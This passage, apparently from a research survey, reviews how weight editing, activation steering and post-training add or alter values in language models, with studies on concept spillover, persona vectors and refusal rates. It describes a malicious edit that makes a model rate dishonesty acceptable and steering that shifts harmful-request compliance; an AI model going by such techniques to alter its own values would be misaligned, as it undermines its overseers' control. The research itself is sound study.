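Other abilities barely changed. On Llama-3-8B, averaged over five edits, no method changed any of four general scores by more than 1.2 percentage points. For example, accuracy on yes-or-no questions went from 62.2% to between 61.0% and 62.0%, and accuracy at telling whether one sentence follows from another went from 85.2% to between 84.5% and 85.2%. The arithmetic score is weak evidence, because 99.6% before editing looks too high for a model of this size. The other scores fit Gu and colleagues' finding that the harm from ROME built up over many edits. A developer who added a value by editing in a hundred separate judgments could not count on changes this small.

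### Damage or generalisation

Suppose that after the malicious edit about the group project, a model also rates padding a CV and keeping a lost wallet as acceptable. The edit may have led the model to judge dishonesty more favourably in general, which would be a coherent generalisation and the kind a developer would hope for after a benevolent edit. It may instead have blurred the model's concept of honesty, so that the model no longer classes these acts as dishonest. Or it may just have made the model more likely to answer "acceptable".

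Moral accuracy alone can't always show whether an edit has blurred a model's concept of right and wrong or made it give the same answer every time. Huang and colleagues balanced their datasets between good and bad actions, so a model that called everything acceptable would score about 50%. A fall from 80% to 50% could therefore have either cause. A fall to 10% would be better evidence that the concept survived, because a model has to distinguish right from wrong quite well to pick the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

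Better evidence would come from asking the edited model several kinds of question about each scenario:

| What the edit changed | "Did the student mislead anyone?" | "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this unacceptable?" |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of honesty | More errors than before | Erratic answers, especially on unfamiliar cases |
| The evaluation of dishonesty | Same answers as before | Yes to the first and no to the second |
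| A habit of giving one answer | Same answers, unless the habit reaches these questions too | The same word to both |

A further check would use cases where the principle that usually supports the edited behaviour counts against it. For example, if a teammate who did no work asks for an equal share of the credit, agreeing would mislead the teacher. A model that had become more honest after the benevolent edit would refuse, but one that had only learned to share credit would agree.

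It would also help to know which other judgments an edit changes. A ROME edit affects other inputs wherever keys overlap, and that overlap may have little to do with morality. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, for example, probably overlapped because their names are similar. Researchers could calculate the key overlap for each pair of scenarios, ask people how morally similar the scenarios are, and see which measure better predicts the changes in judgment. If moral similarity is the better predictor, the model has probably generalised, but if key overlap is, the edit has spilled over. These explanations may be hard to separate where the model already gives similar keys to morally similar acts.

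As with the edits to the months, this experiment needs a control, which here would be an equally large edit to a fact with no moral content. If that edit lowered moral accuracy just as much, the moral content of the original edit would not explain the drop. Huang and colleagues show that the shift happens and leaves some general abilities intact, which makes widespread damage unlikely. Their general tests don't cover honesty or harm, so they can't rule out damage to the moral concepts.

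### From false facts to new values

The evidence on belief depth concerns facts, and a false fact conflicts with other facts. To believe that the Kansas amendment passed, a model has to give up the real result and its account of what happened to the law afterwards. It can favour the amendment without giving up either, because it can regret the defeat and still report it accurately.

The main reason to expect less damage from a new value than from a false fact is that a value need not contradict anything the model believes. In the ring experiments, where a single edit could cause representation shattering, edits that contradicted the other facts did far more harm than edits that fitted them. A value that contradicts nothing should avoid that part of the harm. It might resemble a fact about an event after the model's training data ends, which Slocum and colleagues found the easiest kind to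 implant and the hardest for a probe to detect. Scrutiny should also turn up less evidence against a value, since no observation refutes a preference for candour over tact in the way that the orbits of the planets count against the false law of gravity.

However, if a model has already learned to be tactful, the new value must compete with that tact. A critic of the new value could appeal to the user's feelings, just as a fact-checker would appeal to evidence. Reversing a value that many of the model's inferences rely on, such as its disapproval of cheating, may be more like implanting an egregious falsehood than adding a new event.

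The problems with weight editing carry over to values more easily, because most of these problems don't depend on whether the content is true. Gu and colleagues attribute the harm to the size of the weight changes. AlphaEdit did poorly on the Kansas story because the story was hard to split into subject-object pairs, and a value with exceptions and reasons would be at least as hard to split.

The success of document training with facts is less certain to carry over to values, because a value has to affect what a model does. In a rare comparison, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* tests some models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations and others fine-tuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The political conversations had weaker effects on questions further from the training topics, but they still affected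 results on a separate task that measured gender bias. The documents changed the sentiment the models expressed when asked about the topic directly, but not how the models behaved on downstream tasks.

That seems to conflict with the smart oven result, where models trained on documents did act on what they had learned. This may be because code for an oven needs a temperature, so the false fact determines what to write. A report on the cruelty of factory farming doesn't determine what to put in a recipe unless the model also cares about the animals. But the two kinds of training differed in both content and format (one used conversations, the other documents), and either could explain the result.

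Values also lack a counterpart to the truth probe, which Slocum and colleagues could train on hundreds of statements that everyone agrees are true or false. A probe for values would have to separate the model's own values from its knowledge of people's values, and most text that praises honesty is evidence of both. Researchers could test the probe on cases where the two differ, such as a character in a novel who admires a successful fraud, and check whether its output matches the character's view or the advice the model itself gives.

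## Adding value directions to a model's activations

Unlike a weight edit, activation steering is temporary, so any harm to a concept ends when the developer stops adding the vector. Steering usually shifts every activation at a layer by the same amount, so the harm has to come from what later layers do with the shifted activations.

### Extracting a direction

Researchers usually find a value direction by averaging a model's activations over answers that express the value and over answers that don't, then subtracting the second average from the first. If the activations average (4, 5) for honest answers and (1, 1) for evasive ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the honesty direction from the earlier examples. Any other difference between the two sets of answers ends up in the vector too. If the honest answers were also longer, adding the vector would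 make the model's answers longer.

An older version of the method uses pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer at the end. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that what the model writes next may not match the chosen answer. In one question, a user has discovered buried gold and asks whether to keep it or tell the authorities. Cao and colleagues filled in the answer that favoured keeping it and added a vector for wealth-seeking, but Llama 2 still advised against claiming the gold in secret. Their own method trains the vector on full answers so that adding it makes the desired answers more likely and the opposite ones less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse.

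Some behaviours may not have a single direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the multiple-choice method on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed the same way, and when the two sets of activations separated well along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Seven ways of wording the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A developer could therefore choose among several honesty vectors, and each might have different side effects.

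### Spillover between everyday concepts

Researchers can measure how closely good and bad are tied to other concepts inside a model, which matters for the dispute over thick concepts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) started from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For 32 of the scales, they built a matching axis inside two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. To build each axis, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted the model's activations for one word in each pair from those for the other, and averaged the differences.

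The positions of the 360 words along these axes matched people's ratings fairly well, with correlations from about 0.3 to above 0.8. Scales that people treat as related had axes that pointed in similar directions. The three most important directions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 axes in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with the roughly 9% expected if the axes had all been at right angles. The most important direction closely matched the contrast between positive and negative, so much of the models' everyday vocabulary carries an evaluation.

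Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered single words. They asked each model whether it associated a word more with "soft" or "hard", for example, and recorded the probability of each reply. They repeated the question after adding a vector along one of the other axes to the word's activations at one layer. The added vector was 0.33 times as long as the activation, so it could turn the activation by at most 19 degrees. Steering a word along one axis also changed the model's ratings of it on the other axes, in proportion to those axes' cosine similarity with the steered one, as the spillover formula predicts. For example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" should make the model more likely to call it soft.

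Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but steering also had about a tenth as much effect on the scale it targeted. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general. Its axes also shared somewhat less of their variation, so part of the difference could still come from its concepts being further apart. A fairer comparison would steer the large model more strongly, so that the intended effect was the same in both models.

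It is also unclear whether this spillover counts as damage. People who hear that a piano sounds beautiful may well expect it to sound soft, and a model that makes the same inference is using its concepts properly. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite an old argument by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that overlap between representations lets a network generalise by extending what it learns about one concept to related ones.

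An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), supports them. It examined the vectors that models assign to words before the first layer. It applied whitening, which other researchers had used to reduce side effects by making directions overlap less, and the correlation between the words' positions and people's ratings fell by about 20%. But whitening changes the whole space at once. A developer who only subtracts the bluntness component from an honesty vector leaves the model's own directions unchanged, so this result doesn't show that the narrower correction would do similar harm.

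### Predicting side effects on behaviour

Steering a model's whole answer has less orderly effects than steering a single word. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, conciseness and admitting uncertainty. They built a vector for each behaviour and applied the vectors that worked, about 50 per model, to three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models answered six kinds of request, from coding problems to angry complaints, and a separate model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

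Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction was not enough to cause these effects. About 64% of the variation came from one pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. Much of the spillover may therefore be a change in how much the model explains rather than in its concepts.

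Cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained only 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

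Adding a vector for one behaviour can change another behaviour even when their vectors are orthogonal, because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the direction along which a probe detects it at a later layer. For example, a thoroughness vector (1, 0) and an uncertainty vector (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Suppose the layers in between change nothing, and a probe at a later layer detects thoroughness along (0.8, −0.6) and uncertainty along (0.6, 0.8). Each vector then raises its own behaviour's score by 0.8, but the thoroughness vector also raises the uncertainty score by 0.6, and the uncertainty vector lowers the thoroughness score by 0.6.

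Ong and colleagues built their forecasts on this distinction. They learned a matrix W from ordinary, unsteered text to predict an activation four or five layers after the steered one. For a steering vector v and a probe r for some other behaviour, the predicted side effect is r · Wv. In the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast of whether the behaviour would increase or decrease was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common answer.

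Forecasts of a new vector's side effects are still rough. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the predicted and measured rankings of each vector's side effects had a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.39, while two halves of the measurements agreed at 0.83 to 0.91. A behaviour's usual sensitivity to steering of any kind was a better predictor of how large an effect would be. The scores also depend on the judge model. A second model largely agreed with the judge, but in a blind check people reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 behaviours.

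The difference in methods helps reconcile the two sets of results. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the representation of one word and asked the model a direct question about it, whereas Ong and colleagues steered at every position and judged complete answers. Cosine similarity seems to be a decent guide to how a model's concepts are related but a poor one to what the model will do. Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's similarity to the direction for refusing requests did not predict its effect on refusals. A developer therefore can't assume that an honesty vector is safe just because it is at right angles to the refusal direction.

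### When the push is too strong

All of these experiments kept the steering weak enough for the text to stay coherent. To study stronger steering, Xu and colleagues distinguished a model's preference from what they call utility. When the model is asked for a restaurant review, preference is how far it favours a positive review over a negative one, and utility is how likely it is to produce a readable review of either kind. Steering should change preference without changing utility.

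In practice utility falls too, which they put down to pushes that carry activations out of the thin, familiar region that later layers handle well. They describe how well the later layers cope with a push of strength m by

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)⁻ᵖ

Here m₀ is the strength at which the push returns the activations to the familiar region, and L and p set how quickly performance falls as m moves away from m₀. Utility is a constant times D(m), plus an offset. Preference is (αm + β)D(m) plus an offset, where α measures how well the vector aligns with the preference and β is the model's starting point.

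To see the trade-off, set m₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 0.5 and α = 1, with β and the offsets at zero, and let utility start at 4. Both quantities are in log-odds, so 0 means even odds:

| Strength of the push | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Utility | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Increasing the strength of the added direction from 0 to 5 raises preference by 4.5 and lowers utility by 0.4. Increasing it from 20 to 40 raises preference by only 0.8 and lowers utility by 0.8.

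Curves of this form usually explained more than 95% of the variation in Xu and colleagues' measurements. But the curves are flexible, with separate settings for positive and negative pushes, and many other mechanisms could produce the same shape. Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the activations had moved from the familiar region.

If their account is right, pushing hard along a concept's direction makes the model incoherent without changing the concept itself. A vector that works at low strength would then do less harm. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to raise preference while keeping both the positive and the negative answers likely. On Gemma 2 9B, these vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of the target concept, instruction following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for a plain difference of averages.

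### Claims that steering does no harm

Jin and colleagues report that their method, ConVA, controls ten basic values without hurting a model's performance or fluency. It also worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the target value. Cao and colleagues argue that steering should preserve a model's general abilities because a single vector acts at one layer and changes no weights.

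Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found that scores on the MMLU exam questions fell as they steered harder towards a value. They chose the strongest setting that lowered the score by less than five points.

ConVA may avoid this because a gate limits when and how strongly it intervenes. Herbster and colleagues also found that an honesty vector did less harm when they applied it only to activations that looked dishonest. But if the gate stays closed on exam questions, the exam score will stay the same even if the model's concept of honesty is damaged when the gate is open. A gate also changes the distances between activations, because it moves only some of them.

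Exam scores are a weak test of conceptual damage even without a gate. They should reveal whether a model has become incoherent or forgotten a lot of chemistry, but few exam questions depend on whether a cruel act gives its victim a grievance. Multiple-choice questions also miss some changes, because adding a direction that raises the model's scores for all four options equally doesn't change its answer.

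The survey of 360 words could provide a better test. A researcher could steer a model towards honesty, ask it to rate the words on the other scales, and compare its ratings with people's. Suppose the model originally rates three words 1, 2 and 3 for softness, in line with people. If steering changes these ratings to 2, 3 and 4, the model rates all three words as softer but still ranks them correctly, and the correlation with people's ratings is still perfect. If steering changes them to 3, 1 and 2, the correlation drops to −0.5, which indicates damage to the model's concept of softness.

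### Repairing a concept by removing a direction

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used a similar test in *Value Entanglement* and found that direct intervention improved a concept. They asked whether language models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high prices. They wrote 68 sentences that described good and bad deeds with different numbers of grammatical errors. Another 68 described a deed and an object of known price, such as a nurse at a kidney donation wearing a $25 or a $7,500 watch.

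People's ratings of grammar had almost nothing to do with morality. Some models mixed them up. Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water projects. The table shows how strongly each set of ratings correlated with the same model's moral ratings:

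| | Grammar and morality | Price and morality |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The confusion was mostly in one direction. Moral content distorted the models' ratings of grammar and price, but their moral ratings stayed close to people's. The confusion also appeared in the activations of versions without post-training, so post-training can't be the only cause. The newer proprietary models in the study, including Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, distinguished morality from grammar about as well as people did.

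Cho and colleagues then found a morality direction d in the open models by contrasting answers about very good and very bad deeds. They replaced each activation x with x − αd(d · x). Setting α = 1 removes the activation's component along d, and setting α = 2 reverses it. In Qwen, the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings also improved. Gemma and Mistral gave similar results. Cho and colleagues counted only changes larger than the effect on an unrelated task, judging the sizes of animals.

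The repair lowered the correlation between Qwen's ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies. A developer could avoid this by removing the direction only when a user asks about prices, but would then have to recognise those questions.

The intervention may not have repaired Qwen's concept of price. When Qwen saw the objects on their own, its ratings already had a correlation of 0.78 with real prices, and moral content interfered only when it appeared with the objects. Removing the morality direction probably reduced that interference in the ratings and left the representation of price mostly unchanged.

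Whitening reduced the overlap between a model's concepts and made them less like people's. Cho and colleagues also reduced overlap but made the concepts more like people's, because the overlapping concepts were different ones. People associate softness with kindness, so a model should too, but they don't think a sentence is ungrammatical because it describes something wicked. Likewise, whether spillover from an injected value counts as damage depends on whether people would make the same connection. For example, making a model more honest may reasonably make it blunter, but it shouldn't make it worse at arithmetic.

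### Prompted and intrinsic values

Adding a vector may also change how a model represents other people's values. A model can express a value without instructions, which Han and colleagues call intrinsic expression, or because it is prompted to hold that value. If both use the same mechanisms, steering the model's own honesty could affect how it portrays a dishonest character.

Han and colleagues used the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security and achievement. They gave models thousands of opening questions from real conversations, once with no instructions and once with a system prompt that described a value to hold. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the researchers took the difference between the two groups' average activations, which gave an intrinsic vector from the answers without instructions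 and a prompted vector from the answers with the system prompt.

The two vectors for each value overlapped at every layer, but not completely. To test the parts they didn't share, Han and colleagues removed from each vector its component along the other. They then steered Qwen2.5 7B with all four kinds of vector and gave it a questionnaire in five languages, in which it rated how much it resembled various people on a six-point scale. The average increases in the target value were:

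| Vector | Whole vector | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.62 |

Schwartz's theory places values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The ten shared directions formed roughly this circle, but the directions that separated prompted from intrinsic values did not. This suggests that steering acts partly on relations among values that the model has already learned. Han and colleagues did not test whether steering preserves those relations.

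The part unique to the intrinsic vector made the model's wording more varied. The part unique to the prompted vector pointed in a similar direction for all ten values and made the model follow instructions more closely, even on tasks such as marking gender correctly in a translation. So a developer who extracts an honesty vector from a model that has been told to be honest may also inject some obedience. That obedience could undermine the honesty if a user later tells the model to hide a mistake. The intrinsic vector has a weaker effect but should add less obedience.

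The overlap could cause problems for the crime novelists' assistant. Williams's anthropologist can understand a village's values without adopting them, but adding a vector along the shared direction might change both the assistant's advice and how it plays a character. Steering it towards benevolence could then make its villains too nice. Han and colleagues tested values that prompts assigned to the model itself, so nobody yet knows whether the effect extends to characters in a story.

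### Steering during fine-tuning

Developers can also use steering to keep a trait out of the weights. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). One use is to subtract such a vector while the model runs. In another, which they call preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

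Adding an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning could keep the model from learning that trait. For example, a set of training examples might have useful medical content and a flattering tone. The model starts with a sycophancy score of 1 and needs a score of 5 to match that tone. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the score reached 5. If the developer adds a vector that raises the score by 4, the score is already 5, so training doesn't push the weights to raise it. When the developer removes the vector, the score returns to 1. If the vector added only 3, training would change the weights to add the missing 1, and the score would be 2 after the vector was removed.

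A follow-up by Chen and Arditi recommended the method partly because it preserved MMLU scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether it also preserved a model's refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three open models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table gives the hallucination results. Harmful compliance is the rate at which harmful requests succeed on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

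| Model | Harmful compliance, no vector | Harmful compliance, full strength | Hallucination score, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where every model still had a hallucination score above 96%. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, and the text stayed coherent. A developer who checked only MMLU and coherence would have concluded that the vector had hardly any side effects.

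The side effect was mostly welcome in this case, but not always. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with harmful requests fell from 67% to 61% on one test, rose from 42% to 59% on another and did not change on HarmBench. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and give no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

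They suggest that the hallucination vector may be partly entangled with refusal. They also suggest, more simply, that training on the hallucination data made the models refuse less and the vector prevented some of that. With no vector, Llama complied with 61% of HarmBench requests after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Adding a random vector of the same length during training would help distinguish these explanations. If it restored refusals as much as the hallucination vector did, the recovery would have little to do with what the hallucination direction represents.

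## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to existing concepts

Developers usually build an assistant by post-training a base model, which has only learned to predict text, rather than by adding vectors or editing single associations. Post-training usually happens in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and the algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Some developers release a copy of the model from each stage, so researchers can compare its concepts across stages.

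### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The simplest test is whether a probe trained on the base model still works on the post-trained model. If that probe fails but a new one trained on the post-trained model succeeds, the information has moved to another direction.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also swap parts between the base and post-trained versions. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. This usually works without adjustment because both versions started from the same weights. If replacing a post-trained model's first eight layers with the base model's makes it behave like the base model, then the difference in behavior comes from the weights in those layers.

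Activation patching does not change the model's weights. The researcher runs one version of the model on a prompt, records its activations at certain words, and inserts them into the other version as it processes the same prompt. Suppose the base model gets 10 questions right and the post-trained model gets 2. If the post-trained model gets 8 right with the base model's activations inserted, the patch has transferred (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 75% of the difference.

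Patching can help distinguish a change in a model's representation from a change in how the model uses it. A language model's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. When a question follows a text, the activations at the text's words hold the model's representation of the text, and the model uses the activations at later words to turn that representation into an answer.

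### Telling human writing from AI writing

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) ran probes on six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions, and for some models also swapped parts between the two versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. The human texts were students' chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, and the AI texts were counterparts to these.

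Laubrock measured sensitivity, or how well a model or probe separates the two kinds of text, as

d′ = √2 × z(A)

Here A is the share of pairs of one AI text and one human text in which the AI text gets the higher score for "AI". The function z converts that share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing, 1 means ordering 76% of pairs correctly, and −1 means only 24%. A general bias towards answering "human" doesn't affect d′, because it lowers both scores in a pair.

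Probes separated the texts well in every model. Their median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries, which is equivalent to telling apart 83%, 97% and over 99% of pairs correctly. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance and often below it.

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of these answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. A drop of that size would take a model from ordering 50% of pairs correctly, which is chance, to about 40%. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. One of the largest drops was Gemma 3 12B's on the textbook summaries, from 1.64 to 0.68. The average drop was similar, at 0.29, when averaged over three wordings of the prompt, but only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three.

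Post-training also changed how the models used information in the prompt. If a prompt says that 80% of the texts are by AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge's log-odds for "AI" should rise by ln 16 = 2.77 for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the log-odds of five of the six models rose too much, by 3.67 to 10.93.

These models may not have a single concept of authorship, which limits what we can infer from the result about a concept such as cruelty. Simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did. In the models Laubrock checked, a probe trained on the newspaper segments sorted the chats the wrong way round, so the signs of AI writing differed between genres.

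### Where the change was

Most of the evidence suggests that the change is in the read-out. At the words of the text, probes trained on one version of a model worked almost as well on the other, losing at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last word of the prompt, where the answer forms, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. Many of the probes on the text had the highest score the test could measure, which could hide small losses. But the chats left more room to detect a loss, and the largest loss there was only 0.16.

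Some information also became harder to recover at the last word, where even newly trained probes did worse after post-training in four of the six model families. The largest drop was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries.

Laubrock then swapped activations between versions of two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers had released checkpoints from every stage of training. On the textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning had lowered d′ from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. Halfway through the network, replacing the activations at positions after the text transferred nearly the whole change, while replacing those for the text itself had almost no effect. Putting the base model's activations at the later positions raised the fine-tuned Apertus back to 0.41.

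Fine-tuning also changed how Apertus represented the text in its lower layers. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the base model at layers 2 to 12 reproduced 22% to 46% of the drop. In OLMo 2, the same swap reproduced none of the drop at any layer. In both models, part of the change was at the words of the instruction that came before the text and already named a person and an AI as the possible authors.

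The weights responsible were also in earlier layers than a changed read-out might suggest. In Apertus, combining the fine-tuned model's first eight layers with the base model's other 24 lowered d′ to −0.50. The reverse combination raised it to 0.59. Both values fall outside the range between the two original models, so combining the layers itself had some effect. Swapping the early layers is enough to produce the difference, but later layers might still do the computation that changes the answer.

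### Post-training that repaired an answer

Laubrock's study is a single-author preprint, and privacy and copyright prevent Laubrock from sharing the authorship texts. It also includes a task with public data, in which post-training had the opposite effect. The models judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Probes on all six base models reached a d′ of 4.54, the highest the test could measure. Some of the base models' answers were far worse:

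| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The figures for the two Gemma base models are less reliable because these models gave "True" and "False" little probability as answers.

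To see what had gone wrong, Laubrock trained probes on simple statements without "not" and applied them to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes got the negated statements backwards, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43. The probes apparently detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained the same way scored 0.69 and 3.05. The direction that separated true from false simple statements now also separated true from false negated ones, to some extent in OLMo 2 and well in Apertus.

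Fine-tuning had also changed the representation of the statement, most of all in OLMo 2. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. It still transferred 75% when the statement came before the question, so the model had encoded the statement without any information about the task. For the other models, the largest share transferred at any layer was 45% (Gemma 3 12B), 23% (Apertus) and 19% (Gemma 3 4B). In all four models, the activations after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onwards.

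Ordinary training can change a representation without harming it. In OLMo 2, the base model's upper layers could use the new representation of negated statements without having been trained with it. A developer who trains a value into a model likewise hopes to change a concept without breaking the computations that depend on it.

### What the examples teach

The training data may explain why post-training helped with one task and harmed the other. In OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

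To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of those conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of who wrote German news articles. One version had correct labels and another had random ones. The table gives the d′ of the answers on the original texts:

| Texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
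| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries but made them worse on the chats. The model still held the information about the chats, since a probe scored 1.32 on them, compared with 1.42 in the base model. Laubrock then applied a probe for AI-written news from the base model to the chats, where its scores ran in the wrong direction. The fine-tuned model's answers had a correlation of 0.68 with those scores. Training seems to have connected the answer to features the model already represented, and these features were misleading in a new genre.

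A model that learned honesty only from customer-service answers could likewise get it wrong in a private letter. However, the experiment does not explain the original drop in sensitivity, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce it.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) had already found that training builds on what a model has. Prakash and colleagues studied how a Llama model keeps track of which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did this better than the original, but with essentially the same components. They patched activations between versions and traced the gain to components that had become better at tracking the position of the right object. The counting models that kept an old ability under a thin "wrapper" also fit this pattern.

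How much fine-tuning contributes depends on the prompt. Nuti and colleagues add up, over all layers, what the original model's layers would have contributed at the last word (P) and what fine-tuning added (F). They then use the lengths of P and F to calculate fine-tuning's share, ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖). This share was much smaller on ordinary web text than on chat-like prompts, so a researcher who looked for damaged concepts only in ordinary prose might miss much of what post-training had changed.

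### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that a model lost less of its earlier ability when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, comparing versions that did equally well on the new task. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with one method or the other on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested all of them on unrelated benchmarks.

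Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model's answers. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. One of its two forms adds up p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's new probability and q is its old one.

For example, suppose a model asked for an even number answers 2 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct answers the model already gives, so it might raise 2 to 0.75 and 8 to 0.25, a divergence of 0.22 from the original probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always answer 8 would also make the model always correct, but with a divergence of 1.61.

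The "razor" in the title is the claim that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. In a small image classifier, how far the trained model's outputs diverged from the original's on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, it accounted for 71%. The amount of change in the weights predicted forgetting less well. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the correct solution closest to the original classifier and used it to create examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from staying close to the original model's answers and does not require a reward.

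A later paper, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that supervised fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate caused much less loss of general ability, and models still did about as well on the new task. Some earlier comparisons may therefore have overstated how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning has to cause. This is less of a problem for *RL's Razor*, which compared the methods over a range of training settings.

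Laubrock's results for each training stage also fit the razor, though weakly. In OLMo 2, d′ on the textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning, then changed little, to −0.46 after preference training and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning came first, so it may have made changes that the later stages would otherwise have made.

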